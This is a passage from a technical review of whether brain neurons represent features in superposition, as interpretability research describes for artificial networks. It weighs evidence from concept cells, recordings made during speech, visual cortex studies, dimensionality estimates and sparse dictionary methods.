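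In running speech, it is also hard to tell which word a cell is responding to. The stories average 2.6 words per second, or one word every 0.38 seconds. In Quian Quiroga and colleagues' experiment, responses began about 0.3 seconds after a picture appeared and could outlast it. If responses to spoken words are similar, a cell that responds only to "dog" will still be firing when the next two words arrive. Unless the analysis allows for the delay, some of its spikes will be counted as responses to "leash", "Tuesday" or whatever word followed. A concept cell would then appear to respond to many unrelated words, and these apparent preferences would even predict held-out responses if certain words tended to follow one another.

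Presenting a neuron's top nouns again, in new sentences and as pictures, would help to rule out several of these causes.

### Does context change the preferences?

In all 15 patients in Yan and Hayden's data, the weights fitted to two halves of one story resembled each other more than weights fitted to different stories. The researchers conclude that a neuron's preferences change with the story. They also compared models in which firing depended on the word alone, on the word plus its context, or on an interaction between the two. The interaction model did best, and about a quarter of the neurons showed an effect only in that model. In the terms used for controlled tasks, this is nonlinear mixed selectivity for word and context.

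Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, found almost no modulation by context. They recorded 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients. In each session the patient learned four very short stories, two about each of two people or places to which at least one neuron had already responded. One patient, for example, read two stories in which the television host Diego Topa appeared in different settings. The patient saw each story 10 to 15 times and recalled it aloud after each round.

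Thirty-three units responded more to one person or place than to the other. Only one of them also responded differently to the two stories, and none of the 22 that the researchers could follow during recall did. None of the other 704 units distinguished the stories while the patient was learning them. A decoder using all the units identified the person 84 per cent of the time and the story 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Rey and colleagues also tested whether the responses to the two stories were close enough to count as equivalent, and at least 95 per cent were, which makes their result much stronger than a failure to find a difference.

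Rey and colleagues tested whether a neuron's strong response to one person survives a change of setting, while Yan and Hayden compared whole sets of 100 weights, estimated from stories with mostly different nouns. A fitted weight depends partly on which nouns were available to estimate it. A neuron's response to courtrooms is hard to estimate from a story about a farm, so weights fitted to a farm story and a courtroom story could differ even if the neuron never changed. Weights from two halves of the same story would agree better because the halves share subject matter. Simulating neurons with fixed preferences and fitting weights to their responses to the same stories would show how large this effect is.

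Yan and Hayden's evidence for pattern separation, the process by which the hippocampus gives similar inputs distinct patterns, has a related weakness. For nouns that occurred at least five times, they found that the more the contexts of two occurrences differed, the more the population's responses to the noun differed. But they measured context by the same neurons' activity during the preceding 1 to 20 words. If activity drifts slowly, the response to a noun will resemble the responses to the words just before it, and the two measures will be correlated even if meaning has no effect. The comparison with random contexts doesn't remove this problem, because a random context comes from another moment in the recording.

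Some structure in the population's responses persisted across stories. For nouns that appeared in two stories, the distances between responses in one story correlated with the distances in the other at 0.206, compared with almost exactly zero for mismatched words. This correlation is weak, but noise in the responses would lower it, so the true agreement is probably higher.

### Concept cells during running speech

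Yan and Hayden suggest that concept cells and polysemantic neurons lie on a continuum, and that the experiment determines which kind appears. Isolated pictures favour neurons dedicated to one thing, while speech, in which thousands of concepts pass quickly, favours polysemantic ones.

Differences in method could produce much of the same contrast. Quian Quiroga and colleagues required a response of five standard deviations and set aside the 861 units that never reached it. Yan and Hayden's measures include every small variation in firing. If a neuron responds strongly to one person and weakly to a range of other things, the first method will classify it as a concept cell and the second as a broadly tuned neuron. *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2025) reports graded responses of this kind. The researchers analysed spikes as they arrived and chose new pictures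 by how similar they were in meaning to those that had already evoked a response. The responses of concept cells weakened gradually as the pictures became less similar in meaning, most steeply in the hippocampus. The weaker responses should therefore be to related things rather than unrelated ones.

In Waydo and colleagues' model, a neuron either responds or does not, with the same probability for every stimulus. Populations simulated this way should not reflect similarities in meaning, which is consistent with Yan and Hayden's finding that their simulated concept cells did not match GPT-2's embedding space. However, *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019) analyzes recordings of 4,917 units from 25 patients who saw 100 images, and finds that abstract meaning governs the population's patterns of activity. A population of concept cells with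 graded tuning might therefore pass the tests that the simulated cells failed.

Rey and colleagues' results are also relevant to the proposed continuum, because almost all the neurons they recorded kept the same preference while the patient looked at pictures and learned a story, and most kept it during recall. Placing a person in a story was evidently not enough to change what a concept cell responded to, although a four-sentence story about a pictured celebrity is very different from a podcast. To test the continuum directly, researchers would have to identify a concept cell using pictures, then record it during a long story that includes the name of the person it responds to among thousands of other words.

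### Other recordings of word meaning

A study of balanced bilinguals offers evidence that hippocampal responses depend on meaning and not only on sound. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, a 2026 paper in *Cell* according to Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?*, reports neurons whose responses to equivalent words, such as "tierra" and "earth", are correlated. These two words sound nothing alike, so a neuron that responded only to sound would not be expected to respond to them similarly. This study and Franch and colleagues' finding that individual neurons respond to words from several unrelated categories both come from the same group as Yan and Hayden's study, so neither independently confirms polysemantic tuning.

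Two studies of other parts of the brain support Yan and Hayden's claim that context affects how single neurons respond to words. But they also describe neurons with recognisable specialities, which would be unexpected if the neurons' preferences were scattered and unrelated. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024) describes neurons in the left prefrontal cortex that responded selectively to specific word meanings and whose activity changed with the sentence. In *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons across the frontal and temporal cortex while people spoke. Some neurons followed parts of speech or the grammatical relations between words, and others followed the larger structure of the sentence. Together, these neurons captured both grammar and meaning in context.

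Bausch and colleagues find that largely separate populations of neurons in the medial temporal lobe represent an item and its context, and that their coordinated activity links the two. If so, a memory of a particular person in a particular place need not depend on neurons that represent both.

### From many words to superposition

Yan and Hayden argue that language is an ideal case for superposition because it involves a vast number of concepts, few of which occur together. Elhage and colleagues' results with sparse features make this plausible, but the argument doesn't show how many features the recorded neurons represent.

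Their encoding model can't be used to find that number. It describes 498 neurons as weighted sums of 100 components, so in the equation h = Wf there are nearly five times as many units as features. Every neuron can have a nonzero weight on every component even when there are enough dimensions, just as a random rotation makes every unit in a layer polysemantic. The components are also poor candidates for the features that superposition requires. They are directions in GPT-2's embedding space that the researchers chose for how much variation they capture, and they are not sparse, since nearly every noun has some value on all of them.

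The neurons came from 15 people, about 33 from each on average. In one patient, 100 components would outnumber the recorded neurons, and decoding all of them accurately would come much closer to demonstrating the strong form of superposition in that sample. The published tests show only that classifiers can sort new words into high and low on these components better than chance. A decoder can do that while recovering a small part of each component's variation.

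## Visual cortex: single neurons compared with combinations of neurons

If features lie in combinations of neurons, as superposition proposes, the combinations should be easier to interpret than single neurons. Visual cortex is a good place to test this because experimenters can show a monkey thousands of pictures in one session and repeat some of them many times, which isn't possible with long stories. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) ran the same test on an artificial network and on three sets of brain recordings. Combinations scored higher than single units in all of them, and they suggest that the brain may use superposition.

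### Scoring a direction by its top pictures

The test applies to any direction in a layer's activity, whether that is a single unit or a weighted combination of units. It ranks a set of pictures by how strongly they activate the direction and keeps the top five, x₁ to x₅. The interpretability index is then

II = the average of sim(xⱼ, xₖ) over pairs of the top five pictures

where sim measures how alike two pictures are. Klindt and colleagues tried three measures: average colour, category label, and LPIPS, which compares the responses of an image-recognition network to the two pictures.

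Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. In that experiment, people saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new pictures would also activate it strongly. Klindt and colleagues replaced the person with a simple rule, which chose the new picture closest by LPIPS to any of the nine strong ones. In the early layers of the image classifier ResNet50, the rule predicted people's choices with a score of up to 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The agreement did not extend to later layers, so they used an early layer for the rest of their work on the network.

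This is limited support for using the index on the brain. Two of the three brain datasets include the inferior temporal (IT) cortex or a face area within it. IT cortex lies near the end of the visual pathway and resembles a network's later layers more than its earlier ones. The participants also judged only single units, so the check did not directly test the index on combinations.

The researchers looked for combinations using K-means, which sorts pictures into K groups so that the pictures in each group produce similar patterns of activity across all the units. They used the average pattern of each group as a direction. They tried 128, 256 and 512 groups in a layer of 256 units, and each time the groups had a higher average index than the units. A sparse autoencoder also found directions that scored higher than single units, but lower than the K-means groups.

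### Three sets of brain recordings

The first brain dataset contains recordings from 449 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques that were shown 447 faces and 932 other objects. K-means found groups of faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters, and these groups were easier to interpret than the individual sites. The second dataset covers 159 neurons from a face area and 2,100 pictures of faces, and the result was similar.

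The third consists of fMRI recordings from eight people, who each saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. Klindt and colleagues report the interpretability comparison for one of the eight. Groups scored higher than voxels in every visual area. The gains were larger for colour similarity in early areas and for category similarity in later ones. Groups also matched better than voxels between people and between sessions.

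### Why combinations can win without superposition

A combination of units can have a higher index than a single unit even if every unit is monosemantic and free of noise. Suppose each of ten units encodes one independent yes-or-no property of a picture, such as whether it is mostly red, and each property is true of half the pictures. The top five pictures for one unit all share its property, but any two of them agree on each of the other nine only half the time, so they agree on an average of 5.5 properties. The pictures closest to the centre of a K-means group have to resemble it on all ten units. With 50,000 pictures, about 49 will have any given combination of properties, so the closest five can agree on all ten. The groups can therefore have a higher index than the units even though the layer has ten features in ten perpendicular directions.

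A fair comparison would use random centres, each defined by the activity that a randomly chosen picture produces. The experimenter would then take the five pictures with the most similar activity. If random centres score as well as K-means centres, the index mainly measures how much information the whole population carries about pictures. Random directions served the same purpose in the study of BERT. Klindt and colleagues tested points on the line between two centres in the artificial network and found that the index fell. But a point midway between two distant groups may be far from every picture, and its closest pictures may come from both groups, so centres based on real pictures would make a harder comparison.

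The researchers also found a gap between units and groups in untrained networks, so the gap doesn't depend on learned features. Similarity in colour best predicted what activated the untrained network, and category became more important after training. Nobody can record from an untrained adult brain, but an experimenter could pass the same pictures through an untrained network with as many units as there were recorded neurons, and add realistic noise. This would show how large a gap to expect from the pictures alone.

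Noise gives combinations a further advantage in the brain. If n cells have the same preference and independent noise, averaging them preserves the signal and divides the size of the noise by √n. If the noise in each pair of cells has a correlation of ρ, the ratio of signal to noise improves by a factor of

√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With 25 cells, the ratio improves by a factor of 5 if the correlation ρ is 0 and by a factor of 2.7 if ρ is 0.1. When ρ is 0.1, no number of cells could improve the ratio by more than a factor of 3.2.

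Adding together the spikes of even a few cells can change the index a great deal. Suppose a Poisson cell averages 6 spikes for a picture of a dog and 2 for any other picture. If an experimenter shows it 1,000 pictures once each, including 10 of dogs, about three of its top five will be dogs, and the other two will be there by chance. If two dogs have a similarity of 1 and any other pair has a similarity of 0, the index is 0.3. If the experimenter adds up the spikes of four such cells with independent noise, the top five will almost always be dogs, giving an index of 1, even though each cell is monosemantic and the four together represent only one feature.

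Showing each picture several times could reveal how much of the gap between single cells and combinations is due to noise. Averaging one cell's responses to four showings reduces noise as much as pooling four cells does. An experimenter could add repeats until the single cells were as reliable as the combinations, then compare the two again.

Klindt and colleagues also added units in pairs and looked for sums with a higher index than either unit alone. Most pairs did worse, but some did better, in both the network and the monkey recordings. Pairs with correlated activity tended to gain more, which would be expected if the gain came from pooling similarly tuned cells, since their activity is correlated. The best pairs need testing on new pictures because the 449 IT sites form 100,576 pairs, and some will score highly by chance.

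### Counting groups and unmixing voxels

Even a real advantage for combinations would not imply superposition, because perpendicular features that are rotated away from individual neurons also make combinations clearer than single neurons. The angles between feature directions could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would first have to subtract each neuron's average response. Firing rates are never negative, so any two raw patterns of activity tend to overlap.

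The number of groups isn't conclusive evidence about superposition either. For most of the network analysis, Klindt and colleagues used as many groups as units, so every group could have its own dimension. They also tried 512 groups with 256 units, but K-means will divide any large set of pictures into however many groups the researcher chooses. Each picture belongs to only one group, so the test never requires a decoder to separate two groups that are present together. A test of the strong form of superposition would need pictures that contain several features at once.

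The fMRI result has another explanation because, as Klindt and colleagues point out, voxels are already mixtures of cells. Combining voxels can partly undo that mixing. It can also average out noise, which would help groups match better between sessions. Researchers could test this explanation by simulating voxels from monosemantic cells and checking whether the same analysis produces the same gap. They would have to record from isolated neurons in the same areas to find out what the real cells do.

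### Single face neurons and single factors

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) had already drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the 159 face neurons. They asked whether single neurons follow single properties of a face. To get a list of properties, they trained a network called a β-VAE, which compresses each face into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the face from them. β sets the strength of a penalty that encourages the numbers to vary independently.

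The network learned 11 such numbers, or factors, which appeared to represent properties such as age, hairstyle and smiling. When 300 people chose a label for each factor from 17 options, an average of 32 per cent chose the same label, compared with 12 per cent expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11 to 70 per cent, so some factors had a much clearer meaning than others.

Higgins and colleagues then predicted each neuron's firing from the factors and measured how much the prediction depended on a single factor. The β-VAE scored higher on this measure than every other model they tested, and about as high as small groups of real neurons used as predictors in its place. When they replaced the neurons with random weighted averages of all 159, the scores fell sharply. This is good evidence that the neurons' own axes are special, because the scores would have fallen much less if the neurons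 had already been arbitrary mixtures. But all the weights were positive, so the averages shared a large component. A rotation would be a cleaner comparison because it preserves the distances between responses.

In another test, the researchers used the activity of 12 neurons to rebuild faces that the network had never seen, estimating each number from one neuron. The closest competing models needed 27 and 30 neurons.

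However, the match between neurons and factors was far from complete. Higgins and colleagues compared the best single factor for each neuron with a 50-dimensional model of faces. The single factor explained more than half as much variance as the full model in only about 10 per cent of the neurons. The rest may mix several factors or follow one that the β-VAE missed. The second is plausible because the same method found at least twice as many factors in a more suitable collection of faces.

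In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) applied this approach to human fMRI and found that the factors predicted responses well, but voxels are too coarse to show whether single neurons follow single factors.

Klindt and colleagues reanalysed the 159 neurons and found that K-means groups matched the β-VAE's factors even better than single neurons did. The two results are compatible if several noisy neurons respond to each factor. Suppose a neuron responds only to age, and age accounts for a quarter of the variance in its responses, so its correlation with age is 0.5. The average of four such neurons with independent noise has a correlation of 0.76 with age, even though none of them combines age with another factor.

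The recordings provide some support for this explanation. Higgins and colleagues found considerable redundancy, with several neurons having similar preferences. The monkeys also saw each face only three to five times, so a neuron's average response contains substantial noise.

### The energy cost of mixing factors

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, suggest why the brain might represent factors in separate neurons. Suppose two factors, e₁ and e₂, vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so one that follows e₁ alone needs a baseline of at least 1. A neuron that follows 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ needs a baseline of at least 1.4, because its rate could fall that far below the baseline.

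Both neurons' responses have the same variance, but the mixed neuron fires more on average. If energy use is measured as the average squared firing rate, the pure neuron uses 1.33 units and the mixed neuron uses 2.29, or 72 per cent more. Whittington and colleagues prove that when a population represents such factors linearly with a fixed total variance, it uses the least energy if each neuron represents at most one factor.

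The linearity assumption is essential. A correction to the paper describes a nonlinear code that mixes factors, represents the input perfectly and uses half as much energy as the best linear code. A second theorem, in which the neurons have to reconstruct mixed inputs, assumes at least as many neurons as factors, which excludes the strong form of superposition.

The theory also suits factors such as age, which vary in both directions around an average, better than it suits sparse features. Suppose two features are each present 5 per cent of the time and are otherwise zero. A neuron that adds them with equal positive weights needs no baseline, because neither feature can push its activity below zero. It uses only 5 per cent more energy than a single-feature neuron with the same variance. Mixing therefore takes little extra energy for the sparse features that superposition requires.

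### One feature that excites and one that suppresses

A neuron with a baseline firing rate can signal by firing either more or less than that rate. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Franke, Karantzas and colleagues, 2025) reports that many neurons in the visual cortex do both. The study covered 453 macaque neurons from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 394 from V4, an intermediate area. Many of these neurons fired steadily while the screen was grey. One kind of picture raised a neuron's firing above this baseline, and a different kind lowered it below. The same pattern appeared in three visual areas of the mouse.

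In their illustration, concave curves excite a neuron and a green dotted texture suppresses it. A researcher who looked only at the pictures that excite the neuron most would see the curves and call the neuron monosemantic.

To find both extremes, Franke and colleagues built digital twins, models fitted to recorded neurons. Each twin has a core, which is an image-recognition network shared by many neurons. A separate readout for each neuron weights the core's outputs to predict that neuron's firing. In each session, a monkey saw 7,500 to 15,000 different pictures and repeated showings of a smaller test set. The researchers kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose predicted responses to the test pictures had a correlation above 0.4 with their average recorded responses. They then ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and selected those with the highest and lowest predicted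 responses.

Most of the analysis covers neurons with graded responses, identified by the low skewness (lopsidedness) of their response distributions. For all 168 such neurons in V4, the ten most activating pictures were significantly more alike than random pictures, and so were the ten least activating. In V1, this held for the most activating pictures in 293 of 315 neurons and for the least activating pictures in 281.

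### What a digital twin adds and what it may impose

A digital twin, like an artificial unit, gives the same response to a picture every time, so chance spikes no longer affect which pictures rank highest. Researchers can also use it to search for preferences too rare to find in a recording session. But the rankings can now be distorted by the model's errors instead of by noise. At the lowest accepted correlation, 0.4, a twin accounts for only 16 per cent of the variance in a neuron's average responses. Searching a million pictures for the most extreme predictions also tends to select pictures for which the model is wrong, much as selecting the highest spike counts favours pictures that happened to produce extra spikes.

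Two checks reduce this concern. Franke and colleagues tested the selected pictures on separately trained models, including one with a different design for V4, and these models also predicted extreme responses. They also looked at pictures that the monkeys had actually seen. When neurons with graded responses were shown the test picture with the lowest predicted response, their firing usually fell below baseline. This is direct evidence of suppression, though the researchers acknowledge that differences in effective contrast might explain part of it.

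Neither check shows that the coherence of the pictures comes from the neurons. In V4, the core is a fixed network trained to recognise images, and each readout is a weighted sum of its outputs followed by a function that keeps the prediction positive. Random weights might also select similar-looking pictures at both extremes. The researchers compared the selected pictures with random pictures, but pictures selected by random readouts would be a better control. They did simulate two standard types of V1 cell, one of which had no coherent pictures at the low end, but those simulations used simple filters instead of the core.

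The shared core could also make neurons look more alike than they are. Franke and colleagues found that pictures at one neuron's extremes often strongly excited or suppressed other neurons, including neurons from a different monkey. Some of this overlap may reflect the features available in the core, since all the V4 predictions used it. The recorded responses to the repeated test pictures could be used to check this without a model.

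### Two features or one axis

A neuron with opposite responses to two kinds of picture could be tracking a single property with two ends, such as age, which would make it monosemantic. It could also be polysemantic, combining two unrelated features like the unit in the earlier example with activity h = f₁ − f₂. In either case, the pictures at each extreme of its response would form a coherent group.

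Franke and colleagues describe a continuous axis between a neuron's most and least activating pictures. To test this, they measured the similarity of about 200,000 pictures to each extreme and used both similarities to predict the V4 twins' responses. For neurons with graded responses, the similarities explained an average of 23 per cent of the variance, compared with 4 per cent when random pictures replaced both extremes. The axis therefore helps predict the twins' responses but leaves most of their variance unexplained.

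This result doesn't rule out two features, because f₁ − f₂ would also change steadily from one extreme to the other. Replacing one extreme with a random picture made the predictions worse, which slightly favours two features. If the extremes were exact opposites, like old and young, similarity to one would largely determine similarity to the other, so replacing one would have little effect on the predictions. But the similarity scores are imperfect, and two imperfect measures of the same axis can predict better than one.

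The researchers saw no consistent relationship between what excited a neuron and what suppressed it, which also suggests two features. However, they did not measure this relationship in terms of properties such as colour or shape. A reviewer of *Dual-feature selectivity* wrote in published comments that it is still unclear what the axes are and how they arise.

Pictures that contain both features would be a more direct test. An experimenter could draw concave curves with a green dotted texture, for example, although no face can be both old and young. If the neuron's activity follows f₁ − f₂, its response to the combination should be close to its baseline, as it would be with neither feature present. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes monkey visual neurons in words, using pictures from both extremes. Such descriptions could help experimenters design combined pictures.

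The distribution of a neuron's responses is also relevant evidence. Skewness is zero both for a neuron whose responses form a bell curve and for one that rises for dogs, falls for clocks and ignores everything else, if dogs and clocks are equally common. Kurtosis can distinguish the two neurons if dogs and clocks are also rare, because it is then much higher for the dog-and-clock neuron. Rare features would also seldom interfere with each other, which favors superposition. Responses that form a bell curve constantly vary around their average, which one would not expect from a neuron that represents a few sparse features.

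*A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) also found that V4 neurons have preferred and "anti-preferred" pictures. It suggests that this seemingly doubles the population's capacity for feature selectivity. Storing two features per neuron would double the number of features only if different neurons had different pairs and a decoder could recover every feature. The sharing that Franke and colleagues report makes the first condition doubtful. If 200 neurons draw their 400 preferences from a pool of 50 features, there are four times as many neurons as features, and each feature can have its own dimension.

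## What can be inferred from a small sample of neurons and stimuli

The strong form of superposition requires more recoverable features than dimensions. A brain area can have as many dimensions as it has neurons, but experimenters record only a tiny share of those neurons. Yan and Hayden's 498 neurons came from 15 people, each with tens of millions of neurons in the hippocampus. Recovering 1,000 features from those 498 neurons would not show that the hippocampus represents more features than it has neurons.

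### Recording two neurons out of four

Suppose an area has only four neurons and represents four features with these patterns:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Clock | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lipstick | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Boar | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The patterns are all perpendicular to each other, so there is no superposition, and a decoder connected to all four neurons can read each feature exactly, even when all the features are present.

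An experimenter who records only neurons 1 and 2 sees four directions in a plane, 45 degrees apart. To read a feature from these two neurons, the experimenter multiplies each neuron's activity by its number in the table, adds the products and doubles the result to make up for the missing half of the pattern. A dog alone gives readings of 1 for dog, 0.71 for clock, 0 for lipstick and −0.71 for boar. If features are either present or absent, a threshold of 0.85 identifies any feature that appears alone. A dog and a lipstick together give a reading of 1.41 for a clock that isn't there, but such mistakes are rare if features rarely occur together. The two recorded neurons therefore have a packing degree of 2, although the features don't overlap in the full area.

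The same thing happens in larger populations. The table below compares two populations of 1,000 neurons. One represents 1,000 perpendicular features, randomly rotated relative to the neurons, and the other represents 10,000 features in random directions. Each entry is the typical size of the cosine similarity between two features' patterns across the recorded neurons, assuming no noise.

| Neurons recorded | 1,000 perpendicular features | 10,000 overlapping features |
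|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 900 | 0.011 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.032 |

With 100 neurons, the two populations look almost the same. They become easy to tell apart only when the experimenter records most of the cells. In an area with millions of neurons, the overlap between patterns in a few hundred cells is almost no evidence of whether the features overlap in the whole area.

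Sampling can't make a neuron polysemantic, since its responses don't depend on which of its neighbours the experimenter records. If every neuron responded to only one feature, the activity patterns for different features wouldn't overlap in a sample. Overlap in a sample is therefore evidence that features are spread over several neurons, but not that the area has too few neurons to represent them separately.

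### Estimating dimensions from few stimuli

Researchers could instead compare the number of features with the dimensionality of the area's activity. Neurons with identical responses add no dimensions, so a million neurons might vary along only a few thousand. A small sample of stimuli also limits this estimate, because once each neuron's average response is subtracted, the responses to P stimuli can span at most P − 1 dimensions. The roughly 94 pictures in Quian Quiroga and colleagues' first sessions could have revealed at most about 93 dimensions, however many neurons the electrodes recorded.

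Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a formula for the combined effect of few stimuli and few neurons on the participation ratio, the measure of dimensionality that Posani and colleagues used in the mouse cortex. If an experimenter records Q neurons' responses to P stimuli without noise, then approximately

1/(measured ratio) = 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true ratio)

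The formula assumes that all three numbers are large and that overall response strength is similar across stimuli and across neurons. With 1,000 stimuli and 100 neurons, the measured ratio would be 48 for an area with a true ratio of 100, 83 for one with a true ratio of 1,000, and 90 for one with a true ratio of 10,000, so the tenfold difference between the last two areas would almost disappear.

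Noise that is independent in each neuron has the opposite effect, because it adds variance in every direction. Suppose 100 neurons carry a signal with a variance of 10 along each of five directions, and each neuron also has noise with a variance of 1. Even with unlimited stimuli, the participation ratio would be about 32 instead of 5.

Chun and colleagues correct for noise with a form of cross-validation that needs only two showings of each stimulus. If a neuron's true response is 2 and its noise variance is 1, the square of a single response averages 5 instead of the correct 4. The product of its responses on two showings does average 4, because the noise on the two showings is unrelated. To correct for the small sample, they also leave out products that use the same neuron or stimulus twice where the formula calls for different ones.

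In simulated data with 50 true dimensions, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. In subsets of recordings from mouse, macaque and human visual areas, the corrected estimate again changed least with the size of the subset. The method assumes that the recorded neurons are a random sample of the area, or that the experimenter knows how to reweight them. Electrodes pick up active cells more often, so this is not a safe assumption. The correction also does not remove activity caused by a movement that a picture provokes every time, because that activity repeats along with the signal.

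Dimensionality may also keep rising as experimenters record more cells. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) found in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* that it grew in proportion to the number of neurons recorded in rat sensory cortex. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025) found in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* that it levelled off in larval zebrafish as they added randomly chosen signals from across the brain. They recorded about 2,000 signals per fish, each probably from several neighbouring neurons.

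The same statistics can produce both results. If all neurons have the same variance and the squared correlation between two of them averages 0.01, the participation ratio is 50 for 100 neurons and 91 for 1,000, and it never exceeds 100 for any number of neurons. An experimenter with a few dozen cells would see the ratio grow nearly in proportion to the number of cells. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity across brain areas* extrapolates beyond the recorded cells in a similar way, and notes that this assumes the correlations stay the same in a larger population.

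Even a perfect estimate of the participation ratio can be lower than the number of dimensions that features could use. Suppose 1,000 perpendicular features have variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000. Each has its own dimension, but the participation ratio is 34. A researcher who recovered all 1,000 features and compared that number with the participation ratio would wrongly conclude that the features were in superposition.

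The rare features that suit superposition contribute especially little to such measures. An on-off feature present once in 1,000 stimuli has a variance of about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for one present half the time. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* reports that tens of neurons are enough to identify the dominant patterns of shared variability in monkey visual cortex, but this doesn't mean that tens of neurons would reveal thousands of rare features.

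### Whether brain areas are short of neurons

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, according to the figures Waydo and colleagues used. If those objects were the only features, even the hippocampus alone would have enough neurons to dedicate about a thousand to each.

Waydo and colleagues' estimates also show that neurons can share features even when there is no shortage of neurons. Their figure of 5 million active neurons per object implies a total of roughly 900 million in the areas they considered. That is enough for 30,000 objects to have 30,000 dedicated neurons each. Each neuron in their model still responds to many objects because each object activates so many neurons.

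Spreading a feature over many cells protects it against damage and noise. But if the cells share some of their noise, averaging over more of them stops helping long before their number reaches millions, so protection against noise alone is a weak reason to use millions of cells for one object.

The case for a shortage is stronger if the brain represents much more than objects. About 450 million pairs can be formed from 30,000 concepts, and a memory might need to distinguish one person in one place from every other such pair. But a population of neurons can represent a pair by adding the patterns for its two parts. It needs a separate feature for the pair only if the combination matters in some way that its parts don't capture, and nobody knows how often that happens.

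Energy use does not clearly favor either dedicated or shared cells. Cells dedicated to rare features would mostly be idle but would still use energy to stay alive. Sharing cells among features would leave fewer to maintain, and in Whittington and colleagues' model it requires little extra firing when features are sparse. But interference between features produces errors, and correcting them could require more cells and spikes.

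Wiring may be a tighter limit than the number of cells. Each human eye has over 100 million light-sensitive cells but only about a million fibres in its optic nerve. A neuron in the cortex typically receives only thousands of connections, so it is limited much like an experimenter with a small sample. In the four-neuron example, a cell connected only to neurons 1 and 2 would receive overlapping patterns that interfere with each other, even though the full area keeps the features perpendicular. Superposition could therefore affect what information a single cell can get from its inputs, even in an area with plenty of neurons. To test this, researchers would need to know which cells connect to which and what they respond to.

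### Sparse dictionaries and brain recordings

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of features chosen in advance. Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, trained one on POYO+, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that predicts what a mouse saw and did from calcium imaging of its visual cortex. The transformer had learned from recordings of 256 mice. It represented each moment as 64 numbers, which the autoencoder reconstructed from 192 latents, with 20 active at a time.

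The reconstruction explained 88.5 per cent of the variance in the 64 numbers. Replacing the original numbers with it reduced accuracy at identifying the direction of moving stripes from about 45 per cent to just above 40 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The latents were more selective than the original numbers. The median latent responded to 40 per cent of the combinations of direction and temporal frequency, while the median original number responded to 90 per cent. Removing the latents for one direction mainly reduced accuracy for that direction.

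The 192 latents, a number Freeman and colleagues chose, form a dictionary of the transformer's activity, not of the mouse's neurons. Several latents tracked which genetic type of inhibitory neuron the experimenters had recorded. Removing the latents for one type reduced the accuracy of identifying it from 0.73 to 0.56 without affecting the accuracy for another type. This is good evidence that the transformer's information can be separated, although some latents still mixed the two types. But the genetic type of the recorded cells is a fact about the recording, not information that the mouse's brain uses, so a feature in this dictionary need not be a feature in visual cortex.

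Other researchers have fitted sparse models directly to neural activity. *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals* introduces deconvolutional unrolled neural learning (DUNL), which treats a neuron's activity as a sum of brief responses to events. Each type of response has a fixed shape over time, called a kernel, and the model estimates when each response occurred and how strong it was. In dopamine neurons, the method separated a response to how noticeable an event was from a response to the difference between expected and actual reward.

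Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes such neurons as encoding several concepts "in superposition". Superposition here means that the components add together, much as in Smolensky's older usage. One neuron's activity over a second, divided into 50-millisecond bins, is a list of 20 numbers, which gives more than enough dimensions for two kernels. Separating the kernels shows that the neuron carries two signals, but does not show that a population holds more features than it has dimensions. Ba also asks whether the components that such methods extract are the true ones.

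Applying DUNL to the spikes in *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* is even further from a test of superposition. DUNL was given the times of the odour pulses and fitted a single kernel to each neuron in the olfactory cortex. This allowed it to estimate how strongly the neuron responded to each pulse, but it wasn't used to find unknown features across the population.

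*A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* is a more direct counterpart to the work on language models. Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina train sparse encoder-decoder networks on neural recordings, and their pipeline recovered the true features of a synthetic dataset. In a real recording, the latents would still depend on which cells the experimenter sampled. In the four-neuron example, a dictionary fitted to only neurons 1 and 2 could correctly find four overlapping directions even though the area has no superposition.

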